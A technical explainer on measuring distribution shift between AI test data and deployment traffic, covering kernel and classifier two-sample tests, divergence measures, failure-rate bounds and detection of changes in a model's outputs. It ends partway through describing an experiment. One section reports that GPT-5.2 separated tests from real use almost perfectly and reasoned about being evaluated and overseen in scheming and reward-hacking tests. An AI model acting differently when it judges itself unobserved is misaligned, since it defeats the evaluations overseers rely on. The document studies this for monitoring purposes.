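The sampling error of MMD does not grow with the number of features, so kernel tests gained a reputation for working well on high-dimensional data. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue that this reputation is wrong because the MMD between the two distributions shrinks as features are added. They also object to the examples earlier researchers chose, such as an experiment by Gretton and colleagues in which every feature shifted by the same amount, so each added feature brought more evidence of a shift. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence between the distributions constant as the number of features grows.

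They did this with normally distributed data in which only one feature shifts, by one standard deviation, so the KL divergence is always 0.5. The MMD test lost power as they added features, whatever bandwidth they used. With the bandwidth γ set to the median distance, MMD² is about 0.03 for ten features and 0.0004 for 768. It shrinks in proportion to one over the number of features, which is the slowest rate any bandwidth achieves in this case. If the bandwidth is too small, MMD² shrinks exponentially. For data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, bandwidths larger than the median distance gave more power.

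Suppose one feature shifts by 0.3 standard deviations and each sample has 1,000 prompts. By a normal approximation, an MMD test at the 5% level detects the shift over 99% of the time if there are ten independent features, but only about 30% of the time if there are 768. Separate KS tests on all 768 features would detect it more than three quarters of the time, even after correcting for multiple tests.

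If the same shift were spread evenly over all 768 features, each would move by only 0.011 standard deviations. The separate tests would do hardly better than chance, while the MMD test would still detect the shift about 30% of the time. Which method is better depends on whether the shift is concentrated in a few features. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found, to their surprise, that separate tests did about as well as joint ones.

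### Combined kernels, learned kernels and energy distance

A developer who doesn't know the scale of the next shift can use several bandwidths. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the MMD estimates from several kernels into one statistic, using a Mahalanobis weighting to account for correlation between the estimates so that nearly identical kernels don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

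The developer can also learn the kernel by training a network on half of the data to produce features on which the two samples differ as much as possible relative to the noise, then running the MMD test on the other half. Picking the best of ten kernels on the same data used for the test would invalidate the p-value. If the ten results were independent, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 40%. Instead of splitting the data, the developer can repeat the whole selection within every shuffle.

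Energy distance avoids the choice of bandwidth by using plain distances:

2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

Energy distance equals MMD² with a kernel built from distances, up to a constant factor, and *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) treats energy-distance and MMD tests as equivalent. For one feature, energy distance is twice the area under the squared difference between the cumulative curves, so it is closely related to the Cramér–von Mises statistic. Unlike that statistic, it depends on the feature's units. Reddi and colleagues' warning about high dimensions also applies to distance-based tests.

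### Training a classifier to tell P from Q

Kernels compare prompts by a similarity that someone has to specify. A classifier can learn from the data which differences matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every test prompt 0 and every deployment prompt 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the prompts and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
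3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If P and Q are the same, each label is equally likely to be either value whatever the prompt, so any classifier will be right half the time on average. With 1,000 held-out prompts, accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 53% about a 60% chance of detecting the shift, and one with 55% about a 94% chance. Using more data for training usually improves the classifier but leaves fewer prompts for the test.

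They used the method to test whether papers from two subject categories at a machine-learning conference had the same distribution. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of categories. The standard MMD test detected it in 88–100% of trials, depending on the pair. Rabanser and colleagues' much larger network detected few shifts in small samples, probably because it had too little training data.

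Accuracy also discards information, since a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) shows that for normal distributions with different means and known covariance, a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy loses at most a constant factor in power compared with the best possible test. That loss may matter when there are few samples and many features.

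Unequal sample sizes cause a worse problem. Suppose a developer has 9,000 test prompts, of which 10% contain a document, and 1,000 deployment prompts, of which 50% do. Among the prompts with documents, 900 come from the tests and 500 from deployment. A classifier that uses only this feature is most accurate if it answers "test" for every prompt, which gives 90% accuracy, the same as with no shift. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) analyses this failure and corrects it by changing the classifier's cut-off. In the example, the classifier should answer "deployment" whenever the predicted probability of deployment exceeds 10%, deployment's share of the data. The developer then measures accuracy on each sample separately.

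The classifier's most confident predictions help explain a shift. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift even between the official MNIST training and test images. Many of the images that the classifier told apart most confidently were sixes, and the average six leaned slightly further to the right in the training set. The shift did not harm the digit recognizer. To judge harm, they labelled the examples that the classifier most confidently assigned to the new data and checked the original model's accuracy on them. This method needs few labels, but it deliberately selects unusual examples, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the overall failure rate.

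### From accuracy to total variation

A classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on total variation. Let A be the set of prompts that it labels as deployment. With equal numbers from P and Q, it is right about a share Q(A) of the deployment prompts and 1 − P(A) of the test prompts, so

accuracy = ½Q(A) + ½(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)).

Total variation is the largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take for any set A. The best accuracy a classifier can reach is therefore (1 + TV)/2, a result that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls folklore. If the share of prompts with documents rises from 10% in testing to 50% in deployment, the best rule based on that feature labels prompts with documents as deployment and the rest as testing. It is right 70% of the time, which matches a total variation of 0.4.

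A real classifier may not find the best set, but whichever set it uses,

TV ≥ Q(A) − P(A).

The right-hand side is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The bound holds for any classifier and any sample sizes, apart from sampling error. If a classifier is 55% accurate on samples of equal size, total variation is at least 0.1. An accuracy of 50% doesn't rule out a shift, because a better classifier might still separate the samples.

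### Telling tests from real use

The bound applies directly to the experiment in which Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. The transcripts came from conventional tests, real ChatGPT conversations, and simulated deployment, which consists of new replies to real conversations. If A is the set of transcripts labelled as tests, the bound gives a minimum for the total variation between the real conversations and each of the other two groups.

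| Transcripts | Number | Labelled as tests | TV from real use, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.946 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1,000 | 100% | 0.946 |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 3,000 | 100% | 0.946 |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0.945 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% | 0.935 |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 809 | 99.51% | 0.941 |
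| Simulated deployment | 224,000 | 5.12% | 0.002 |
| Real deployment | 300,000 | 5.38% | |

Every conventional test is thus almost completely separate from real use. The smallest bound, 0.935, is based on just 360 transcripts, but allowing for sampling error lowers it only to about 0.92. The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

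The figures for simulated deployment are much weaker evidence, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any total variation. The detector looked for signs of a test, and a simulation could lack those signs but differ from real use in other ways, such as what its search tool returns. If the transcripts are independent, even the small gap between 5.12% and 5.38% is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.00003). A stronger check is to use a classifier to distinguish simulated from real transcripts, as Williams and colleagues did for coding work. When a model was given a real and a simulated continuation side by side, it picked their best simulator's continuation as the real one 49.5% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

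The near-total separation of conventional tests from real conversations matters because a model can act on any difference it can detect. A model that misbehaves whenever it judges a situation to be real, and judges as accurately as this detector, would misbehave in about 1% of the OpenAI-Proof QA transcripts and about 95% of real conversations. A model could behave differently in tests without intending to deceive anyone. For example, training on many exam-style problems could give it habits that appear only when a prompt looks like an exam.

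A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The detector recognized nearly all the transcripts from the scheming and reward-hacking tests, but GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in only 26.8% of the scheming tests and 1.2% of the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.018% of real use. Williams and colleagues also looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model is being overseen, and found it in 62% of the scheming transcripts, 76% of the reward-hacking transcripts and 0.12% of real conversations. Both kinds of reasoning were judged to have affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployment.

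## The same shifts scored by every measure

Suppose a developer sorts requests to a chatbot into five levels of difficulty. In the tests, 40% of requests are at level 1, the easiest, and only 1% are at level 5. The chatbot fails on 1% of requests at level 1 and 40% at level 5, and its overall failure rate is

R_P = 0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.95%.

After release, the traffic could change in any of four ways:

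- **Shift A:** 5% of all requests move from level 1 to level 2.
- **Shift B:** 15% of all requests move from level 1 to level 2.
- **Shift C:** 5% of all requests move from level 1 to level 5.
- **Shift D:** 1% of all requests move from level 1 to a sixth level, which the tests did not include.

The chatbot's failure rate at each tested level stays the same.

| Level | Failure rate | Tests (P) | A | B | C | D |
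|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 6 | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.95% | 1.95% | 1.95% | 3.90% | 1.94–2.94% |

A and B are harmless because the chatbot fails equally often at levels 1 and 2. C doubles the failure rate. The effect of D depends on how the chatbot handles level 6, which nobody has tested. Ideally, a monitor would ignore A and B, raise an alarm for C and prompt new tests for D.

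The scores in the next table are computed from the exact distributions, so they contain no sampling noise. W_1 and MMD treat the levels as the points 1 to 6 on a line, and MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth γ.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.061 | ∞ |
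| PSI | 0.014 | 0.131 | 0.096 | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0018 | 0.0163 | 0.0107 | 0.0035 |
| Chi-square, χ²(Q‖P) | 0.015 | 0.131 | 0.256 | ∞ |
| Largest ratio q/p | 1.17 | 1.50 | 6.00 | ∞ |
| W_1, in levels | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| MMD, γ = 1 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| MMD, γ = 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 | 0.0196 | 0.0048 |

Only two levels change in each shift, so the scores are easy to check by hand. The PSI of B is 0.15 × ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.15 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.131, and the PSI of C is 0.05 × ln(0.06/0.01) + 0.05 × ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.096. W_1 is the share of requests that move multiplied by the number of levels they cross.

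### Where the rankings reverse

Sudjianto and Burakov treat a PSI above 0.10 as a population change large enough to require recalibration. With that cut-off, a monitor flags B, which leaves the failure rate unchanged, but misses C, which doubles it. With a cut-off of 0.2, it flags neither.

Switching from PSI to Jensen–Shannon doesn't help. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that Jensen–Shannon is about one eighth of PSI when nothing has changed, so the equivalent of a PSI threshold of 0.10 is 0.0125. B scores 0.0163, which is above that threshold, and C scores 0.0107, which is below it, so the answer is wrong in the same way as with PSI.

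PSI ranks B above C because it multiplies the share that moves by the logarithm of the ratio. Level 5 has become six times as common in C, but ln 6 is only 1.79, which isn't enough to outweigh the fact that three times as many requests move in B. Chi-square has no logarithm, and its term for level 5 is 0.05²/0.01 = 0.25, almost the whole score, so it ranks C well above B.

Total variation gives A and C the same score, since both move 5% of requests. It adds up the excess probability and ignores how that excess is spread across outcomes. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give a similar example with ten equally likely outcomes as the reference. One distribution gives 60% to a single outcome and 10% to each of four others, while another gives 20% to each of five. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the reference, but their KL divergences from it are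 1.075 and 0.693.

They also describe a random process whose time to get close to its long-run distribution depends on the measure used. The process has n components, each with 2^n possible values, and it repeatedly picks a component and randomizes it. It gets close within n ln n steps by total variation, but takes 2n ln n steps by KL and n² ln 2 by chi-square. With 100 components, that is about 460, 920 and 6,900 steps.

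W_1 ranks C above B because it also depends on how far requests move. Gibbs and Su show that W_1 is at least the total variation times the smallest distance between two outcomes, and at most the total variation times the largest. On a five-level scale these distances are one and four, so W_1 is between one and four times the total variation. B is at the bottom of this range because its requests move one level, and C is at the top because its requests move four.

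Whether MMD ranks B or C higher depends on the bandwidth γ. With a narrow bandwidth, even levels 1 and 2 count as quite different, so the share of requests that move matters most and B scores higher. With a wide bandwidth, MMD is roughly the change in the average level divided by γ, and C scores higher. The ranking switches at a bandwidth of about 2.4 levels. The usual rule of setting γ to the median distance between requests gives 1 here, so B, the harmless shift, ranks higher.

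Kolmogorov–Smirnov gives the same values as total variation in all four cases, because each shift moves requests in only one direction along the scale. The Anderson–Darling test's average weighted squared gap is larger for B (0.033) than for C (0.019), even though Dolin and colleagues describe the test as giving more weight to the tails, which might seem to suit it to C.

For D, total variation is only 0.01, but KL, PSI and chi-square are infinite. Jensen–Shannon stays finite and scores D about twice as high as A, although D moves a fifth as many requests.

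Verbal labels for the size of a shift are no more consistent. Ba gives rough bands for an estimated divergence: below 0.01 is negligible, up to 0.05 small, up to 0.10 moderate, up to 0.20 noticeable, and anything higher large. By these bands, C is small under Jensen–Shannon, moderate under KL, and large under the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is 0.228.

None of these measures uses the failure rates, so those that rank C above B do so because level 5 is rare or far away. If level 2 had the 40% failure rate instead of level 5, every score would stay the same, but B would be the most harmful shift. Reversing C would halve the failure rate, but the symmetric measures, which here include W_1 and MMD, would give the reversed shift the same score as C.

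### From a distance to a change in failure rate

Write ℓ for the failure rate at each level. The change in the overall failure rate is

R_Q − R_P = Σ (q − p) ℓ = Σ p (q/p − 1)(ℓ − R_P).

The last sum is the covariance, under P, between the ratio q/p and the failure rate. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ratio is √χ²(Q‖P). So

R_Q − R_P = ρ × √χ²(Q‖P) × σ,

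where ρ is the correlation between the ratio and the failure rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the failure rate across levels, about 4.0 percentage points here. For C, ρ is 0.96, because the level that has grown most is also the one where the chatbot fails most often. For B, ρ is zero. Chi-square measures how much the ratios vary, but not whether the categories that grow are the ones that cause failures.

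Since ρ can't exceed 1, the rise is at most √χ² × σ. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities* (2020) presents this as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality and extends it to powers other than the square. Higher powers give more weight to the largest ratios and less to the most extreme failure rates. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) states that chi-square equals the largest value, over all functions, of the squared difference in means divided by the variance. So no tighter limit is possible without more information about where the failures are.

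The earlier limits from total variation, W_1 and the largest ratio also apply here, and KL adds another:

- **Total variation:** the rise is at most TV × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate).
- **KL:** Pinsker's inequality says that TV ≤ √(KL/2), so √(KL/2) can replace TV in the limit above. Once KL reaches 2, this is no better than the trivial limit TV ≤ 1.
- **W_1:** the rise is at most L × W_1, where L is the steepest change in failure rate per level, as *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also shows.
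- **Largest ratio:** the rise is at most (r − 1) × R_P, where r is the largest value of q/p.

These limits are tighter if the developer knows the failure rate at every level. If the developer knows only the overall rate of 1.95%, the total variation and W_1 limits must allow for a failure rate anywhere from 0 to 100% at each level, and the chi-square limit must use the standard deviation of individual outcomes, √(0.0195 × 0.9805), or 13.8 percentage points. If the developer knows the rate at every level, the range is 39 points, the steepest slope is 35 points per level, and σ is 4.0 points. The table gives the resulting limits on the rise, in percentage points.

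| Limit from | B, overall rate known | C, overall rate known | B, all levels known | C, all levels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 15.00 | 5.00 | 5.85 | 1.95 |
| KL, by Pinsker | 18.02 | 17.43 | 7.03 | 6.80 |
| Chi-square | 5.01 | 7.00 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| W_1 | 15.00 | 20.00 | 5.25 | 7.00 |
| Largest ratio | 0.98 | 9.75 | 0.98 | 9.75 |
| Actual rise | 0 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |

All the limits hold at once, so the developer can use the smallest in each column. With only the overall rate known, B can add at most 0.98 points and C at most 5 points. B would add the full 0.98 points if the chatbot failed only at level 2, on 6.5% of requests, and C would add the full 5 points if it failed on every request at level 5. Using several measures together therefore ranks the two shifts correctly here, although total variation and KL alone do not.

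A developer who knows the failure rate at every level doesn't need a limit, because multiplying each rate by that level's new share of requests and adding the results gives R_Q directly. It is 1.95% for B and 3.90% for C. This is importance weighting, in which each test result counts q/p times. The estimate is less precise than it looks when q/p is large. With 1,000 tests, only about ten are at level 5, and the uncertainty in that level's failure rate gives the 3.90% estimate a standard error of about 0.9 points. This would be a good reason to run more level 5 tests.

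For D, importance weighting fails because there are no level 6 results to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that the failure rate can't be estimated consistently without further assumptions when deployment includes inputs the reference distribution lacks. The limits from KL, chi-square and the largest ratio are all infinite. Total variation still gives a useful limit, because 1% of requests can add at most one percentage point to the failure rate. Sixty tests at level 6 with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot fails there less than 5% of the time, so D would add at most 0.04 points.

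The W_1 limit depends on the steepest slope, which can be hard to find in practice. It is easy to find with five levels, but for a neural network with text inputs the developer would have to search every possible input. *TRACE* (2026) calls the exact value computationally intractable and estimates it from gradients. This estimate can be too low if the steepest part lies outside the tested inputs. In the example, without any tests at level 5, the steepest slope would appear to be 3 points per level. The limit for C would then be 0.6 points, less than a third of the actual rise.

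One way to make W_1 more relevant is to define the distance between two levels as the difference in their failure rates. B then scores 0 and C scores 0.0195, exactly the rise in the failure rate. This requires the same information as importance weighting, but a developer could approximate it using expert judgements of risk instead of measured rates.

### What a cut-off allows

We can also ask how much harm a shift could do without setting off an alarm. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) studies this kind of question by assuming that the deployment distribution lies within some neighbourhood of the reference distribution, which can be defined by a limit on an f-divergence or on the ratio q/p.

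In the five-level example, the worst shift with a PSI of at most 0.10 raises the failure rate to about 4.0%, which is barely worse than C. If the rule instead required that no level become more than 1.5 times as common, the failure rate could reach only about 2.4%. B would just pass this rule, and C would set off an alarm. For rare levels, though, a ratio estimated from a small sample can exceed 1.5 by chance.

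### Failures that occur once in 100,000 cases

Suppose the tests show one dangerous response in 100,000, and total variation between the tests and deployment is only 0.01. The rate in deployment can then be as high as 0.00001 + 0.01, or 1,001 in 100,000, which is about a thousand times the rate in the tests. This could happen if a jailbreak that always works spread to 1% of requests.

Total variation would have to be at most 0.00001 to guarantee that the rate no more than doubles. Even for a single category that makes up half of all requests, estimating the change in its share with a standard error of 0.00001 would take about five billion requests in each sample.

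The limits from other measures depend on how rare the failures were to begin with. For B, chi-square limits the new rate to about 116 in 100,000, and the largest ratio limits it to 1.5 in 100,000. For C, the limits are about 161 and 6 in 100,000. The chi-square limit on the rise shrinks with the square root of R_P, while the largest-ratio limit on the new rate shrinks in direct proportion to R_P.

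The Rényi divergences connect the two. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use them to bound how much the probability of a rare event can change when a model's parameters change. A simple bound of this type follows from Hölder's inequality:

R_Q ≤ (R_P × e^(D_α))^((α − 1)/α),

where D_α is the Rényi divergence of Q from P, with order α greater than 1. For C, this limits the rate to 24 in 100,000 at order 5 and 12 at order 10, and it approaches 6, the limit from the largest ratio, as the order rises.

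These tighter limits still require categories that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. If the jailbreak becomes 100 times as common within level 3 but the share of requests at each level stays the same, every score computed from the five levels is zero.

Rare failures can also appear because a released model handles far more requests than the tests contained. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The forecasts cover growth in the number of queries, so a developer still has to check whether users have started asking different things.

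### Every limit assumes no concept shift

All these limits assume that the failure rate for each kind of request is the same in deployment as in the tests. A pure concept shift breaks that assumption but leaves every distance at zero, so every limit wrongly implies that the failure rate can't have risen. For example, if changed answers raised the failure rate at level 1 from 1% to 6%, the overall rate would rise by 2 percentage points, slightly more than in C.

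Some researchers add a second term to cover this. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) bounds the change in risk using total variation and Pinsker's inequality, with a separate term for changes in the correct outputs for given inputs. That term is zero when only the input distribution shifts. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) has separate terms for input shift and concept shift, each multiplied by a constant for how quickly the loss can change. The concept-shift term depends on the correct outputs in deployment, so a developer can't estimate it from unlabelled requests.

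### Which measure suits which shift

The best choice depends on which change the developer is most worried about.

| Feared shift | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests become much longer or harder | W_1, in units that reflect risk | It counts how far requests move, so C scores four times as high as A. |
| A rare, risky category grows | Chi-square or the largest ratio, with deployment in the numerator | Both respond strongly to growth from a small share, and their limits tighten when failures are rare. |
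| Users send requests of a kind the tests lacked | The share of untested requests, reported separately | KL, PSI and chi-square are infinite however small the share is. |
| The mix of well-tested categories changes | Importance weighting, with total variation as a summary | The test results already give the new failure rate, and total variation is the share of requests that moved. |
| One numerical feature changes, and its units or outliers are a problem | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | It uses only the order of the values. |
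| Many small categories change | Jensen–Shannon | It stays finite when a category is empty in one sample. |
| Embeddings change in an unknown way | MMD with several bandwidths | One bandwidth can rank a harmless shift above a harmful one, as with B and C. |
| Features start to occur in new combinations | A classifier trained to tell P from Q | It can learn combinations that tests on single features miss. |
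| Harmful requests replace similarly worded harmless ones | A separate alarm on a harm classifier's output | W_1 and wide-bandwidth MMD give little weight to changes between similar texts. |
| The correct answers change | A fresh labelled sample | Every distance between inputs can be zero while the failure rate rises. |

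## Detecting changes in a model's outputs

A chatbot can change even when its users' prompts stay the same. Its developer may install a new version or edit the system prompt, or a fault may develop on the servers. A monitor that checks only users' prompts will miss these changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In three separate incidents, a modified system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of X.

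### Changed users or a changed system

Let a be the model's response to a prompt x, as distinct from the correct output y. The probability of the pair is Q(x, a) = Q(x) Q(a | x) in deployment, and P factorizes in the same way. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

ln[Q(x, a)/P(x, a)] = ln[Q(x)/P(x)] + ln[Q(a | x)/P(a | x)].

Averaging both sides over deployment gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

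KL(Q(x, a)‖P(x, a)) = KL(Q(x)‖P(x)) + E_Q[KL(Q(a | x)‖P(a | x))].

The first term on the right measures how much the prompts have changed. The second measures how differently the system responds to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts users now send.

Suppose 10% of prompts at release are medical questions, and the chatbot refuses 20% of those and 1% of everything else. Its overall refusal rate is 2.9%. The rate could rise to 6.7% either because medical questions become more common or because the chatbot refuses more of them.

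| | Medical share | Medical questions refused | All prompts refused | Prompt term | Response term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 20% | 2.9% | | |
| Changed users | 30% | 20% | 6.7% | 0.154 | 0 |
| Changed system | 10% | 58% | 6.7% | 0 | 0.035 |

A monitor that tracks only the overall refusal rate gets a KL divergence of 0.019 in both cases.

The split can mislead if the categories are too broad. If users start asking riskier medical questions, an unchanged chatbot may refuse more of them, and the response term rises because the category "medical" doesn't separate riskier questions from safer ones. Long conversations cause another problem, because x then includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. A new version that asks more follow-up questions changes the later prompts too. Comparing only the first turn of each conversation avoids this second problem.

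### Live responses and fixed prompts

The easiest design compares logged responses from two periods. It covers what users actually do, but the developer also has to compare the prompts to separate changes in what users ask from changes in how the model responds.

The other design sends a fixed set of prompts to the live service on a schedule. Because the prompts don't change, the first term is zero, and any difference beyond chance comes from the system. This design can only detect changes that affect the answers to those prompts, so a set of arithmetic questions won't reveal that the chatbot now refuses medical ones. It also can't detect changes in the users.

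The fixed prompts also have to run with the same system prompt and on the same servers as user traffic. Even then, they can miss a fault that affects only some requests. If 16% of requests are affected at random, there is a 17% chance that none of ten test requests will be.

The two designs work well together. If the refusal rate rises in live traffic but stays the same on the fixed prompts, a change in users is the more likely cause, provided the fixed set includes the kinds of prompts that the chatbot now refuses more often.

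### Refusals, predicted classes and grader labels

Most monitors reduce each response to a label, such as "refused", a predicted class or a grader's verdict. Distance measures for categorical data then apply directly, and a change is easy to interpret.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models that choose from a list of options. They used a chi-square test to compare the predicted labels in each window of 50 items with reference frequencies, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raised a false alarm. The test detected 95–99% of shifts in how common the classes were, while detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed them. The shifts were large, with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100 between news topics. A window of 50 is much too small for rare labels. A test at the 5% level on 50 responses has only about a 24% chance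 of detecting the rise in refusals from 2.9% to 6.7%.

A classifier's predicted labels can also show how the true labels have changed, if the proportions of the classes have shifted but the inputs within each class still look the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Their method, black-box shift detection, compares the classifier's predictions before and after the suspected shift, and a companion method estimates the new share of each true class.

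Both methods assume label shift, meaning that inputs with the same correct label look the same as before. A fixed classifier then makes the same errors on each class as before, so its predictions ŷ satisfy

Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) Q(y).

The developer knows P(ŷ | y) from labelled reference data and observes Q(ŷ) in deployment. Together these give a set of linear equations for Q(y), which has a unique solution if the confusion matrix, the table of P(ŷ | y), is invertible. Every class found in deployment must also occur in the reference data.

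For example, suppose a classifier flags 90% of dangerous prompts and 2% of safe ones. When 1% of prompts are dangerous, it flags 2.9% of all prompts. If it later flags 6.4% of prompts, the share of dangerous prompts, s, satisfies 0.9s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.064, so s is 5%. Dangerous prompts have become five times as common, although the flag rate has only roughly doubled.

This fails badly if users start disguising dangerous prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts are dangerous, but the classifier now catches only about 20% of them. The flag rate is still 2.9%, so the monitor detects no change. Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check the assumption without new labels. The developer reweights the reference cases to match the estimated class shares, then uses a kernel test to see whether the reweighted cases resemble the new inputs.

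A change in a fixed classifier's predictions is evidence that the inputs have changed, even if the assumption doesn't hold. The assumption is needed to infer from unchanged predictions that the classes haven't changed. Because the classifier must stay fixed, a developer who often updates the chatbot should use a separate, frozen classifier.

Lipton and colleagues removed half the examples of one handwritten digit. Testing a classifier's outputs detected this change better than testing the images themselves, as in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. Training the classifier more increased the test's power.

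### Why identical weights give different outputs

Labels discard most of what a response contains. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the total variation distance between two systems' distributions over all possible n-token responses.

The two systems can differ even if they use the same weights. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps affects the answer slightly. That order depends on the GPU, the low-level routines (kernels), and which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Providers also approximate on purpose, for example by quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save money. Each token influences the ones after it, so small differences accumulate. If the two systems' next-token distributions are never more than 0.001 apart in total variation,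 their distributions over 500-token responses can still be up to 0.39 apart.

Engineers usually measure such differences with KL divergence, largely because of the chain rule, which has no equivalent for total variation. Under this rule, the KL divergence between whole responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token, which a developer can calculate from the two systems' token probabilities.

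KL divergence can become infinite when systems cut off unlikely tokens. In top-k sampling, a system keeps the k most likely next tokens and gives all others a probability of zero. Suppose k is 20 and rounding makes a token the 20th most likely on one system and the 21st on the other. Only the first system can produce it, so the KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite, even if the token's probability is only 0.1%. The divergence from a system with k = 30 to one with k = 20 is also infinite. Total variation counts only the probability that differs, which is about 0.001 in the first example.

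In an appendix on the choice of distance, Price and colleagues explain that a total variation of 0.01 means someone could pair up the two systems' responses so that 99% of pairs are identical. They also acknowledge that KL divergence can show which of two large changes is larger, while total variation stays near 1 once two systems are very different.

### Estimating total variation from token probabilities

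Price and colleagues adapt an estimator that uses the ratio of the two systems' probabilities for the same response. For a fixed prompt,

TV = E_P[max(0, 1 − Q(a)/P(a))].

The tester draws responses from the reference system, P, and multiplies token probabilities to find each response's probability under P and under the other system, Q. A response that is 80% as likely under Q as under P counts as 0.2, one that is more likely under Q counts as 0, and one that Q can't produce counts as 1. The average of these values estimates the total variation. Because every value is between 0 and 1, no single response can dominate the average, and about 600 responses are enough to estimate the total variation to within 0.05 with 90% confidence.

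The number of queries needed depends on what the service reveals. A query means giving it the text so far and asking about the next token. K is the largest number of possible next tokens, ε is the permitted error, and σ is the typical relative error in the reported probabilities. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Answer to each query | Queries | With n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 |
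|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | 2 billion |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 if σ = 0.019 |

Price and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of queries needed with exact probabilities by more than a constant factor. In a synthetic example with a known answer, it took roughly 600 times as many queries to reach a typical error of 0.05 with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities.

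Noise also makes the estimate too high, because a random difference in either direction adds to the measured distance. Repeating each query and averaging the probabilities reduces this bias. When Price and colleagues compared two settings that turned out to run the same routine, the estimated distance kept falling with more repetitions until it reached the noise floor, the estimated distance between a system and itself. When the two routines differed, the estimate settled at a positive value.

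### The vLLM–SGLang experiment

Price and colleagues then compared vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, using identical weights for a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B. With each program, they generated 512 stories of 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint. They then replayed every story through both programs, forcing each token in turn and recording its probability under that program.

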